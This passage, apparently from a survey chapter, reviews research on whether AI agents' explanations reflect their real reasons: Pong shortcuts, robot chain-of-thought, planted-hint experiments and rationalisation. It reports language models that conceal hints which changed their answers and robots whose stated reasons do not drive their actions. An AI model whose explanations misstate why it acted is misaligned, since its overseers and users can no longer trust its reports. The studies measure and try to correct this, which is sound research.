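An agent can also choose the best available action for a poor reason. The best-known recent example comes from Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. In a sample of play, Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore do very well by watching the opponent and hardly looking at the ball.

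They noticed the problem in agents they had designed to be readable. Such an agent lists the objects on the screen, works out relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and passes these to a decision tree. In the position they examined, the tree chose a move by comparing the height of the agent's paddle with the opponent's, and it largely ignored the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible while leaving it in play. The scores of both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Importance maps for the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which was consistent with the idea that the networks were aiming the ball past the opponent.

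Delfosse and colleagues conclude that such maps may not be faithful. But a map that was bright at the opponent's paddle correctly marked the paddle as important, since hiding it ruined the agent's play. The mistake was to assume that the agent used the paddle as a person would. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), saliency maps for Pong agents were also bright at the opponent's paddle, and at the scoreboard, though an agent needs neither to win. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that agents' attention moved during training from the scores to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle, and only later to their own. Neither finding shows how the agents used the opponent's paddle.

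#### Making the game easier

The network has always had a visible opponent in its input, so a drop in score when the opponent is invisible might only be due to the unfamiliar input. Blüml and colleagues used a gentler change, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This breaks the link between the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball, as disconnecting the lamp broke the link between the lamp and the door.

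A game of Pong ends at 21 points, so the difference in score runs from −21 to 21. Five of the six kinds of agent went from winning to losing badly. A deep Q-network, for example, fell from 19 to −15. The sixth, IMPALA, started out weaker than most of the others but fell only from 9 to 6, so not every good Pong player depends so heavily on the opponent's paddle.

Blüml and colleagues chose changes that make games easier. An agent that does worse on a harder game may just have trouble adapting, but a player who had learned the intended skill should cope with an easier one. The researchers checked this with more than 100 people, who each practised one of 15 games and then tried a changed version. People improved on 13 of the games, including Pong.

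A change that is easy for people could still be hard for a network for unrelated reasons. In Pong, though, an agent that ignored the opponent's paddle would have made the same moves whether or not the paddle stood still, so the drop shows that the paddle affected its play. It takes more evidence to show that the agent used the paddle as a stand-in for the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent moved correctly when the opponent was visible but moved down and missed the ball when the opponent was hidden. A more thorough test would keep the ball in one place, put the opponent's paddle at every possible height, and record whether the agent's paddle followed.

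Dillies and colleagues hope to prevent such shortcuts by giving agents a causal model of the game. Their program, COMET, searches the game's memory for equations that describe how each object moves. In Pong, it got most of the model right, but one rule wrongly said that the opponent's paddle moves at the speed of the ball. The paddle actually moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. COMET selected the false rule, itself a shortcut, because it was simpler and nearly always fitted the data. Dillies and colleagues suggest letting COMET change the ball's speed to check whether the paddle's speed changes too.

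Agents can also become more robust without acting for better reasons. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) described each object's position relative to the player instead of the screen. Over a set of modified Atari games, their agents lost 4% of their score, compared with 30% for agents given screen coordinates. In Pong, however, the opponent's paddle would still be level with the ball after the conversion, so an agent could still follow either the paddle or the ball.

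*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found similar shortcuts in agents that choose when to use software tools. Training could lead these agents to pick a tool because of a superficial cue in the request rather than because the task needed it. The habit largely disappeared when the cue and the task occurred together less than about 80% of the time. An extra reward for using tools only when necessary also removed it, without making the agents worse at their tasks.

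An agent can play well even when its model of the game makes wrong predictions. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five agents that had each learned a model of the game and trained on play that the model generated. All five played about as well as their designers had reported, although the models made mistakes about the ball. An explanation of a winning shot based on one of these models might have predicted events that would never happen in the game.

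Delfosse and colleagues' readable agents had been following the opponent instead of the ball. The researchers corrected this by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The new agents followed the ball and could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In ordinary Pong they averaged 17.5 points and the old ones 17.2, so the scores gave almost no indication that the two groups were following different objects.

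## Agents that state their own reasons

Some agents now write out their reasoning before they act. Language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written in words, before they answer. Some robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and a few of these also write sentences before they move. If the delivery robot wrote "The left corridor is shorter, so I'll turn left", people could learn why it turned left by reading the sentence, provided the sentence gave the robot's actual reason.

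The reason a delivery robot gives for turning left can match the correct reason, the robot's internal reason or the reason a reader expects. Suppose turning left is the best choice because the lift on the right is out of order, even though the left corridor is longer. The robot, however, turns left because of the blue tape. A visitor who knows none of this assumes it turned left because delivery robots take the shortest route.

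| What the robot writes | Correct reason | Internal reason | What the visitor expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lift on the right is out of order" | Yes | No | No |
| "There is blue tape on the left" | No | Yes | No |
| "The left corridor is shorter" | No | No | Yes |

Only the sentence about the tape is a faithful explanation. Someone who knows the building can check whether a stated reason is correct, and the visitor can say whether it sounds right, but someone has to experiment on the robot to find its internal reason.

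### Two routes to the action

An agent of this kind first produces its text $z$ from the observation $o$, and then produces its action $a$ from both:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The observation appears in both factors, so the robot can choose its movement directly from the camera image and ignore the text it has just written. Training doesn't usually prevent this, because developers mostly reward the movement and leave the intermediate steps of the text largely unconstrained (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*).

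Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy selects its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that robots trained on written reasoning could keep their improved performance without writing any at test time. Since there was no written reasoning to guide their actions, the improvement must have come from how training changed the network. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) likewise argues that reasoning helps by shaping a policy's internal representations.

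For a text to be what Foutter and colleagues call mechanistically faithful, its steps must mediate the action. Their driving model writes a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a short command such as "turn right" ($z_3$). Suppose an experimenter overwrites step $k$ with something else, $z_k'$, and lets the model carry on. The model is mechanistically faithful if

$$\Pr(a \mid o,\ z_1, \dots, z_{k-1},\ z_k \leftarrow z_k') = \sum_{z_K} \Pr(z_K \mid z_k')\,\Pr(a \mid z_K)$$

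where the arrow marks the overwriting, $K$ is the number of steps, and the sum runs over everything the last step might say. The left side gives the probabilities of the car's actions after the change. The right side gives what they would be if the new step affected only the steps after it, and the last step alone determined the action. If the experimenter changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, and nothing in the image may pull it back into its lane.

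This definition is too strict. A car that has decided to turn right still has to look at the road to see how sharply to steer, so it would fail the test even if its text correctly explained why it turned. The definition also accepts misleading text. A car that always wrote "left" before going right and "right" before going left would pass, because the text would control its movements, but anyone who believed the text would expect the wrong turn every time. A faithful text must help produce the action, and its words must affect the action in the way a reader would expect from their meaning.

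In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm instructions that named the wrong object, such as "turn on the cream cheese box" instead of "turn on the stove". In one condition, the robot wrote its reasoning from the wrong instruction. In another, they inserted the reasoning the robot would have written from the right instruction. Over 10 tasks, with 600 attempts in each condition, the inserted text raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, but the rate was still 38.0 points lower than with the right instruction.

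The text therefore made up for slightly more than half of the damage. The robot's movements depended on the text, but the wrong instruction probably also affected them independently of it. Inserting text might itself have disturbed the robot a little, and Trinh and colleagues didn't measure how much that affected its success.

### Checking the text for contradictions

Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical as a training target, so they instead check five pairs for contradictions: the image and the description, the description and the justification, the justification and the command, the command and the car's path, and the justification and the path. A text counts as consistent only if all five pairs agree. The two checks on the path address what *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap", the mismatch between a robot's written plan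 and the physical outcome of its movements.

The proof that a mechanistically faithful model would pass every check assumes that words have their usual effects, which rules out the car that swaps left and right. Passing doesn't prove that a model is faithful, because a car could work out its path from the image and separately write a perfectly consistent explanation.

Better driving doesn't guarantee better explanations. Foutter and colleagues compared an existing driving model's explanations for 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The model's path often became more accurate even when its explanation stayed the same or got worse.

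They then trained a network to spot contradictions and used its outputs as part of the reward for their own driving model. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the resulting texts passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded mainly for an accurate path and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning like an expert. The new model's paths were slightly less accurate than those of the model rewarded mainly for accuracy. Google's Gemini model both labelled the network's training data and evaluated the final texts, so some of the improvement may come from a closer match to Gemini's labelling.

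For a harder test, they used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. A model succeeded if its text and path both responded properly to the hazard and agreed with each other. Their model succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and the best other model in 4.6%. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five successes against three. Even a success doesn't show that the model chose its path for the reason it stated, because a painted cyclist could change the text and the path separately.

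### When stated reasons become more correct

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies a language model, Qwen3-8B, that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. There is good reason to speak at about 13% of the decision points, and the reason is always one of five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. The model can run with or without written reasoning.

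Asking the model for reasons changed its behavior. With written reasoning, it spoke at 23.2% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 98.9% without it. But the share of useful opportunities it missed rose from 2.6% to 57.9%. Turning on the reasoning therefore can't show why the model spoke without it, because the model then follows a different policy.

Mendi and Bent trained the reasoning version with two rewards. The first was given only for correct decisions. The second added a 30% bonus if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the correct decision, which was meant to make the model rely on its reasoning. Another language model then sorted the reasons stated in the texts into the five types.

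| | Before training | Rewarded for correct decisions | Rewarded with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stated reasons that match the correct reason | 0.378 | 0.425 | 0.474 |
| Effect of the reasoning's content on decisions | 0.126 | 0.046 | 0.080 |

When Mendi and Bent cut the untrained model's reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of its decisions changed. This figure does not isolate the effect of the content, because any disruption of the format pushes the model back towards speaking all the time. When they used neutral filler of the same length instead, 40.3% of decisions changed. Half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the decisions than filler did, and this difference is the effect of the content.

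Training made the model's stated reasons more correct, but its decisions did not depend any more on what it wrote. So Mendi and Bent warn against taking the rise from 0.378 to 0.474 as a sign of greater faithfulness.

Both rows of the table are rough estimates. Three training runs with the reward for correct decisions gave content effects of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so the fall from 0.126 may be due to chance differences between runs. Two people who sorted 120 of the texts into the five types agreed on only 38.3% of them, so the exact share of correct reasons doesn't mean much.

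Mendi and Bent also used linear probes to look for the internal reason. Before the model had written anything, a probe predicted its decision with a score of 0.664, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the conversation. The probe's score stayed near that level for the first three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. The decision seems to form during the writing, although by the end the probe may partly be detecting a conclusion the model has already written.

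That problem is worse for the reasons themselves. In 89 cases the untrained model's stated reason differed from the correct one. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's answer matched the stated reason in 40.4% of these cases and the correct one in 20.2%. By then the network had already processed its own text, and the probe could have picked up the stated reason from that. Before the model began writing, the probe's answer matched the stated reason in 25.8% of cases and the correct one in 34.8%. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model constructs its stated reason as it writes.

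The model rewarded for correct decisions fits this conclusion less well. The probe matched its stated reason in 51.2% of cases both before and after the writing. That model may have had something like its stated reason before writing, but with only 84 cases this could be chance.

### Hints that models don't mention

Experimenters can avoid having to find an internal reason by planting one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Yanda Chen and others did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

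Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that this is because the new hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledging a hint was broader, and that the model may also have been updated.

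The results depend heavily on that standard. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases, sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, and gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For hints that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, the main judge gave a rate of 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. A model can mention the professor and then claim to have reached the same answer independently, which a phrase search would count as an acknowledgement.

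People who see only the final answer learn even less. A rougher count based on keywords found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, referred to it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers.

Planted hints can show that a model's account leaves something out, but not that it is complete, because the account might include every hint and still be wrong about everything else that affected the answer.

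### Training a model to disclose what moved it

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to teach models to mention such influences. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says that he did it to be helpful. When the experimenter inserts the word "secretly", the model says that he did it to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention "secretly", but should leave it out if the word hadn't changed the answer.

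Let $I$ be 1 if the inserted word changed the decision and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 otherwise. The model receives a reward of 1 when $M = I$ and 0 otherwise. Cheah and colleagues measure success by the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over many examples, which is zero for a model that mentions every inserted word or none of them.

The researchers first trained models on labelled examples to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision. For Llama3.1-8B, the correlation between its answers and the truth rose from −0.013 to 0.537. But these models still failed to cite the words when asked to explain their decisions, so detecting an influence is apparently a different skill from disclosing it. Reinforcement learning with the reward above did produce explanations that cited the words, with correlations of 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B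 and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B.

In Llama3.1-8B, training on single words also carried over slightly to a different kind of influence, hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", on which the model scored 0.178. It did not carry over in Qwen3-8B. For models trained on the teacher hints themselves, the paper lists the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both training methods, which may be a copying error.

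Cheah and colleagues get these explanations after the decision, by pasting the model's answer into a new prompt and asking the model to explain it. The explanation therefore can't have produced the answer and can only report what did. Their training labels also come from the original model, before training, and the trained model may decide differently. The paper is inconsistent about which model's decisions the final scores use. If they use the original model's, a high score shows that the trained model can describe how the original model decided.

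Mentioning a word is also a weak form of disclosure. The researchers detect mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word, so an explanation that named "secretly" only to deny that it mattered would presumably count as a mention.

### Predicting what a model will do next

Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) quote this admission in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and propose a test based on prediction. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

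For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, has to guess what the first will say about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

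NSG is normalized simulatability gain, and Acc is the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the NSG is 0.1 divided by 0.3, or about 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from data on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair usually differed in one or two features. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%, which is good evidence that self-explanations give some information.

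Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

To test whether the benefit came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored between 30.2% and 35.9%, averaged by model family, and the replacements scored between 28.0% and 33.2%. An outside model can't report what happened inside the model that made the decision, so around nine tenths of the benefit was available from explanations that could not be reports of the model's own reasoning.

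The other tenth, though small at between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, is better evidence of faithfulness. It appeared in every family of models, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to privileged self-knowledge. A more modest possibility is that a network that gives too much weight to cholesterol in its diagnoses also tends to mention cholesterol in its explanations. The explanation would then reflect a real habit of the model without being a report on this particular diagnosis.

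An unfaithful explanation can still predict what an agent will do. "It reads the lamp" is a false account of the robot that reads the door, but it predicts every turn the robot makes in its own building. Changing one or two features at a time, as Mayne and colleagues do, would expose many such errors, but they take their cases from real data, so features that always occur together are never separated. An explanation can also be faithful but useless for prediction. "A random draw sent me left" may be a faithful explanation of an exploring robot's turn, but it doesn't help predict the next one. The test measures how useful an explanation is for prediction, which is only some evidence that the explanation is faithful.

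### People who give the wrong reason

People also sincerely give reasons that didn't influence what they did. *Stranger than Fiction* describes the classic study by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson, who reviewed such cases in 1977. They asked shoppers to choose between four nightgowns, or between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured whatever was furthest to their right, but none mentioned its position when giving their reasons. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means answering a question without knowing the answer or intending to deceive.

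Position clearly affected the choices, but some of the shoppers' reasons may still have been true. If being on the right made a pair of stockings seem better, a shopper who said she chose it for its quality could have been right about her reason, even though she was mistaken about the quality. Like Othello, she would have acted on a false belief, and the position would explain why she held it.

*The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes an experiment where that defence isn't available. People chose between two jams, then tasted their choice again and explained why they had preferred it. Sometimes the experimenters secretly gave them the jam they had rejected. In more than half of these cases, people didn't notice and justified a choice they had never made. Cheah and colleagues paste the decision into the prompt before asking for an explanation, so an experimenter could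 do the same to the model by pasting in the opposite decision and checking whether the model justifies it just as readily.

*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson thought people were often wrong about the causes of their behaviour but well informed about their sensations, emotions and plans. Later research suggests that the claim about causes is too general. In the studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people said how much weight they had given to each feature of the options they chose between. The average correlation between these reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices was between 0.57 and 0.86, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

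Even an accurate report may not come from introspection. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* explains that people can also infer their reasons from general theories about how minds work or from watching their own behaviour. A shopper who knows that she usually buys the cheapest brand can correctly say that price decided her choice today without remembering how she made it. Mayne and colleagues' comparison with outside models addresses the same problem, since an outside model can only infer another model's reasons. Experimenters can also rewrite a language model's reasoning, run the model again from the same point and see whether it makes the same choice, which they can't do with a shopper.

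## Whether an explanation must match the agent's reasons

If a shopper says she chose a pair of stockings for their quality, and quality played no part in her choice, her explanation is false, even if she is sincere and everyone believes her. The main argument for requiring explanations to match an agent's reasons applies the same standard to machines. "The robot turned left because the left corridor is shorter" is a claim about what produced the turn. If the robot was following blue tape and its network did not use corridor length, the claim is false, even if the left corridor is shorter and listeners find the explanation convincing.

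This argument doesn't require an explanation to be complete or to be the only correct one. "Because there was tape on the left" can be true without mentioning the network's weights. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can fit the same small network, but an explanation that conflicts with all of them is still wrong. People who doubt that robots have reasons can replace "reasons" with "causes" without changing the rest of the argument.

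An explanation that matches the agent's reasons can also help people predict and fix problems when its surroundings change. Suppose the robot moves to a second building, where the tape marks the longer corridors. Someone who believes the robot chooses short corridors will expect quick deliveries, and may waste days checking its distance sensors when deliveries are slow. Someone who knows about the tape can predict the problem and fix it by moving the tape or retraining the robot with tape in varied places. Both people would have predicted every turn correctly in the first building, so the false belief caused no harm there.

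Truth alone doesn't make an explanation useful. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of programs that identify fake reviews, describes a dilemma between faithful accounts that nobody can use and friendly stories only loosely connected to what the model did. It draws on theories that judge an explanation by the meaning people take from it, under which an account that means nothing to its audience hasn't explained anything to them. This is a good reason to want explanations to be meaningful as well as true, but it doesn't show that truth is unnecessary.

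### Rationales that sound human

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, argue that for some purposes an account of an agent's action need not match the agent's reasons. They want a robot to explain its action the way a person would if they had done the same thing. They call this rationalisation and distinguish it from explanation, which they take to imply an accurate account of how the agent decided. They point out that people often lack full access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, but that others still accept these as giving some insight into the person's mind. Rationalisations are also quick to produce and easy to follow for people who know nothing about action values. Ehsan and colleagues accept that anyone who needs a more accurate account may need other methods as well.

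The researchers tested the idea on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river full of logs. Twelve people thought aloud as they played, which produced 225 actions paired with explanations. The researchers turned these into rules for generating similar sentences, then trained a network to produce a suitable sentence from the state before a move, the move and the state after it. On three maps, the network's sentence matched the right rule between 68.7% and 80% of the time. Always choosing the most common rule would have been right between 16.8% and 20.4% of the time.

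This accuracy shows that the sentences suited the situation. Even a perfect score would show nothing about how an agent chose its moves, because the rules came from what human players had said. The network also used the state after the move as an input, and that state didn't exist yet when the agent chose.

Ehsan and colleagues then asked 53 people to imagine living under a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalisations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers for the utility of its options. Participants found the rationalising robot the most satisfying and the one with the numbers the least satisfying, and all the differences were statistically significant. One participant felt able to "get into" the rationalising robot's mind. If the robot with the numbers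 chose its moves by comparing them, it was the only one of the three that revealed anything about how it decided.

In a later, larger project, reported in *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 2,000 actions that 60 players had explained aloud. In the first of two studies, 128 people rated its rationales on four points, including whether a rationale helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. The generated rationales scored well above randomly chosen explanations from the players, but below the best human ones.

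In the second study, 65 people compared two versions of the generator. One received the whole board and the other only a 7 × 7 window around the frog, which was enough for a Q-learning agent to learn the game. People preferred the whole-board version by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, 46 to 17 for explaining a mistake, and 45 to 18 for explaining unexpected behaviour. They liked its detail and apparent long-term planning, but its rationales could mention logs that an agent with the small window would not have seen.

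Ehsan and colleagues gave the generator moves made by human players, not by a trained agent, so people's ratings can't show whether the rationales matched an agent's decisions. Participants still expected such rationales to reveal how a robot had reached its decision. One preferred the detailed version after a mistake because it would make it possible to "fix a problem within that reasoning".

A rationale need not mislead anyone if its wording makes clear that it doesn't report the agent's own reasons. "A person in this position might move right to avoid the truck" can be true whatever the agent computed. "I moved right to avoid the truck" is a claim about the agent's reasons, and a user who hears only that sentence can't know that the agent's designers didn't mean it literally. The comparison with human rationalisations doesn't remove this difficulty. People accept each other's stated reasons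 partly because they usually have no better evidence. Once Nisbett and Wilson's experiment supplied better evidence, a shopper's remark about quality was no longer enough to explain her choice.

### Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

A different challenge starts from what explanations are for. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information for someone who has a decision to make, and value it by how much it improves the decision:

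$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[u(a_{\text{with}}, s)] - \mathbb{E}[u(a_{\text{without}}, s)]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, $a_{\text{with}}$ and $a_{\text{without}}$ are what the person does with and without the explanation, and $u$ scores the result. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if it finds a disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, and not ordering one scores 0.5.

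The formula doesn't include faithfulness. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite earlier work for the view that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from a program. Heat maps made with LIME, which highlighted the words that seemed to affect the program's output most, raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlapped.

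Random highlighting can't convey anything about how a program works. Perhaps it made the program's verdicts look more credible, and people did better because they followed them more often. In that case the highlighting helped only because the program was more accurate than they were, and it would have done harm if the program had been less accurate.

Usefulness is also a hard standard to meet. In another experiment they reanalysed, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effects of several kinds of explanation ranged from −2 to 1 percentage points. They also cite a review of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

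Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and output can't help a perfectly rational person who already has both. Such explanations help real people only because real people don't make full use of the information they have. But the rational person in the proof also knows how likely every combination of information and outcome is. Someone about to move a robot to a new building doesn't know this, and may want an explanation for that reason.

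The formula also gives different results for different decisions. In one test, another language model stood in for the human judges and had to decide whether a neural network had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed the internal features most important to the network's output. Listing one feature did not change the judge's accuracy, but listing five raised it by 4 percentage points. Features picked at random would presumably not have helped, because the question was about the network itself.

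So on the decision-theoretic account, faithfulness has value whenever a decision depends on how the agent works. The account differs from the matching requirement on true explanations that nobody can use. Suppose a robot turned to face the wall while waiting for a lift, and an engineer discovers why. If the discovery doesn't improve any decision, its value by this formula is zero. Yet it correctly explains why the robot turned, which a false explanation would not do even if it were more useful.

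### Which falsehoods are harmless

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful to what the model computes. If it were, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, she argues, so users can't trust any explanation unless they can tell which ones are wrong.

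Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model, or surrogate, that is supposed to reproduce most of what the first one does, so her argument doesn't apply to a claim about a single action. "The robot turned left because of the tape" can be entirely true even though it could never replace the robot's network, and an experimenter can test it by moving the tape. Disagreements between a surrogate and the original model are also easy to spot, since anyone with access to both can run them on the same input.

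A surrogate that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is much harder to detect. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain its scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A surrogate that uses race could then predict the scores well but describe the program falsely, and measuring how often the two agree would not reveal the mistake.

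Her solution is to use models that people can read. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. But she makes this case mainly for data with meaningful features, and accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision. A robot that steers by camera is therefore a harder case, though she thinks vision models can be made somewhat readable without losing accuracy.

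Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that falsehoods in an explanation aren't a problem in themselves, because scientists often use them on purpose. For example, the ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation.

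Some simplifications work less well. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Under the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory, which Sullivan applies, an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result.

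One of the tests that she derives from this theory concerns the features an explanation leaves out. Let $b$ be the model, $X$ all the features it receives, and $I$ those that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Then

$$b(X \setminus Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subseteq I$$

Hiding any of the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant must leave the decision unchanged. If the robot follows only the tape, an explanation that cites the tape passes this test, but one that cites corridor length instead fails, because it treats the tape as irrelevant and hiding the tape changes the turn. Shi and colleagues' masks are based on much the same principle.

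An explanation can pass the test and still be incomplete. A lit lamp and an open door may each be enough to make a robot turn left. If both are present, an explanation that mentions only one of them passes. Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations. She cites studies in which the best method of this general kind agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and in which researchers got LIME and SHAP to hide the most important feature.

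This view is a good reply to demands for perfect fidelity, but it gives little support to made-up rationales. An idealised explanation may be wrong about details as long as it is right about what made the difference. The rationale "the left corridor is shorter" misidentifies what made the difference.

What counts as a detail depends on the purpose. The map of the London Underground straightens the tunnels, which is harmless for a passenger changing trains but would be dangerous for somebody digging a basement. Passengers know that the map isn't to scale, and physicists know when the ideal gas law stops working. People usually don't know the limits of an explanation of a robot, so Sullivan wants explanations to make those limits clear to users.

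### What different purposes require

| Purpose | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next action in familiar surroundings | Any account that fits the agent's habits, even a false one |
| Deciding whether to follow advice | A justification they can check, or information about performance |
| Repairing a fault | A performance explanation to locate it, and usually a faithful decision explanation to find its cause |
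| Forecasting behaviour in a new setting | A faithful decision explanation |
| Assigning responsibility | A faithful decision explanation, and then a judgement on whether the reason justifies the action |

A false account of an agent's reasons can predict its behavior perfectly as long as conditions stay the same, as with the two robots that read the lamp and the door. A list of a robot's usual turns could be enough for someone who only wants to keep out of its way.

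Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticise researchers for relying on people's ratings of explanations, which show what users think of an explanation but not whether it helps them do anything. Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation instead. In the simplest of their tests, people see a situation and an explanation, then predict the agent's next action. Because some actions are easy to guess, Gyevnar and Towers advise including a group that gets no explanation. A good result shows that the explanation helped people predict the agent in the situations tested, but a false explanation can also do this.

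#### Advice and trust

When an agent gives advice, its own reasons may not matter. If a chess program recommends a move and explains that the move wins the queen, the player can check this on the board. The quality of the move does not depend on how the program found it. Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring such help by people's performance, and cite an experiment that tested how well people solved chess puzzles with an agent's support. They warn that people may also do well without using the explanation.

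Users often can't check the advice. A passenger deciding whether to let a self-driving car continue through heavy rain has to judge how reliable the car is, and may treat a sensible-sounding explanation as evidence that it drives well. A made-up explanation is not evidence of that. Information about performance, such as "this car brakes late on wet roads", would help more. Guo, Ustun and Hullman likewise point out that a plain summary of a model's accuracy can be more useful than a detailed explanation, because it can warn people to rely on their own knowledge.

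Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people trust explanations too readily and rely too much on systems that seem transparent. Following the field's advice on good explanations can therefore make a deceptive explanation more effective, as they showed in a user study. Sullivan reports that Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that LIME could manipulate users' trust.

#### Repairs and new surroundings

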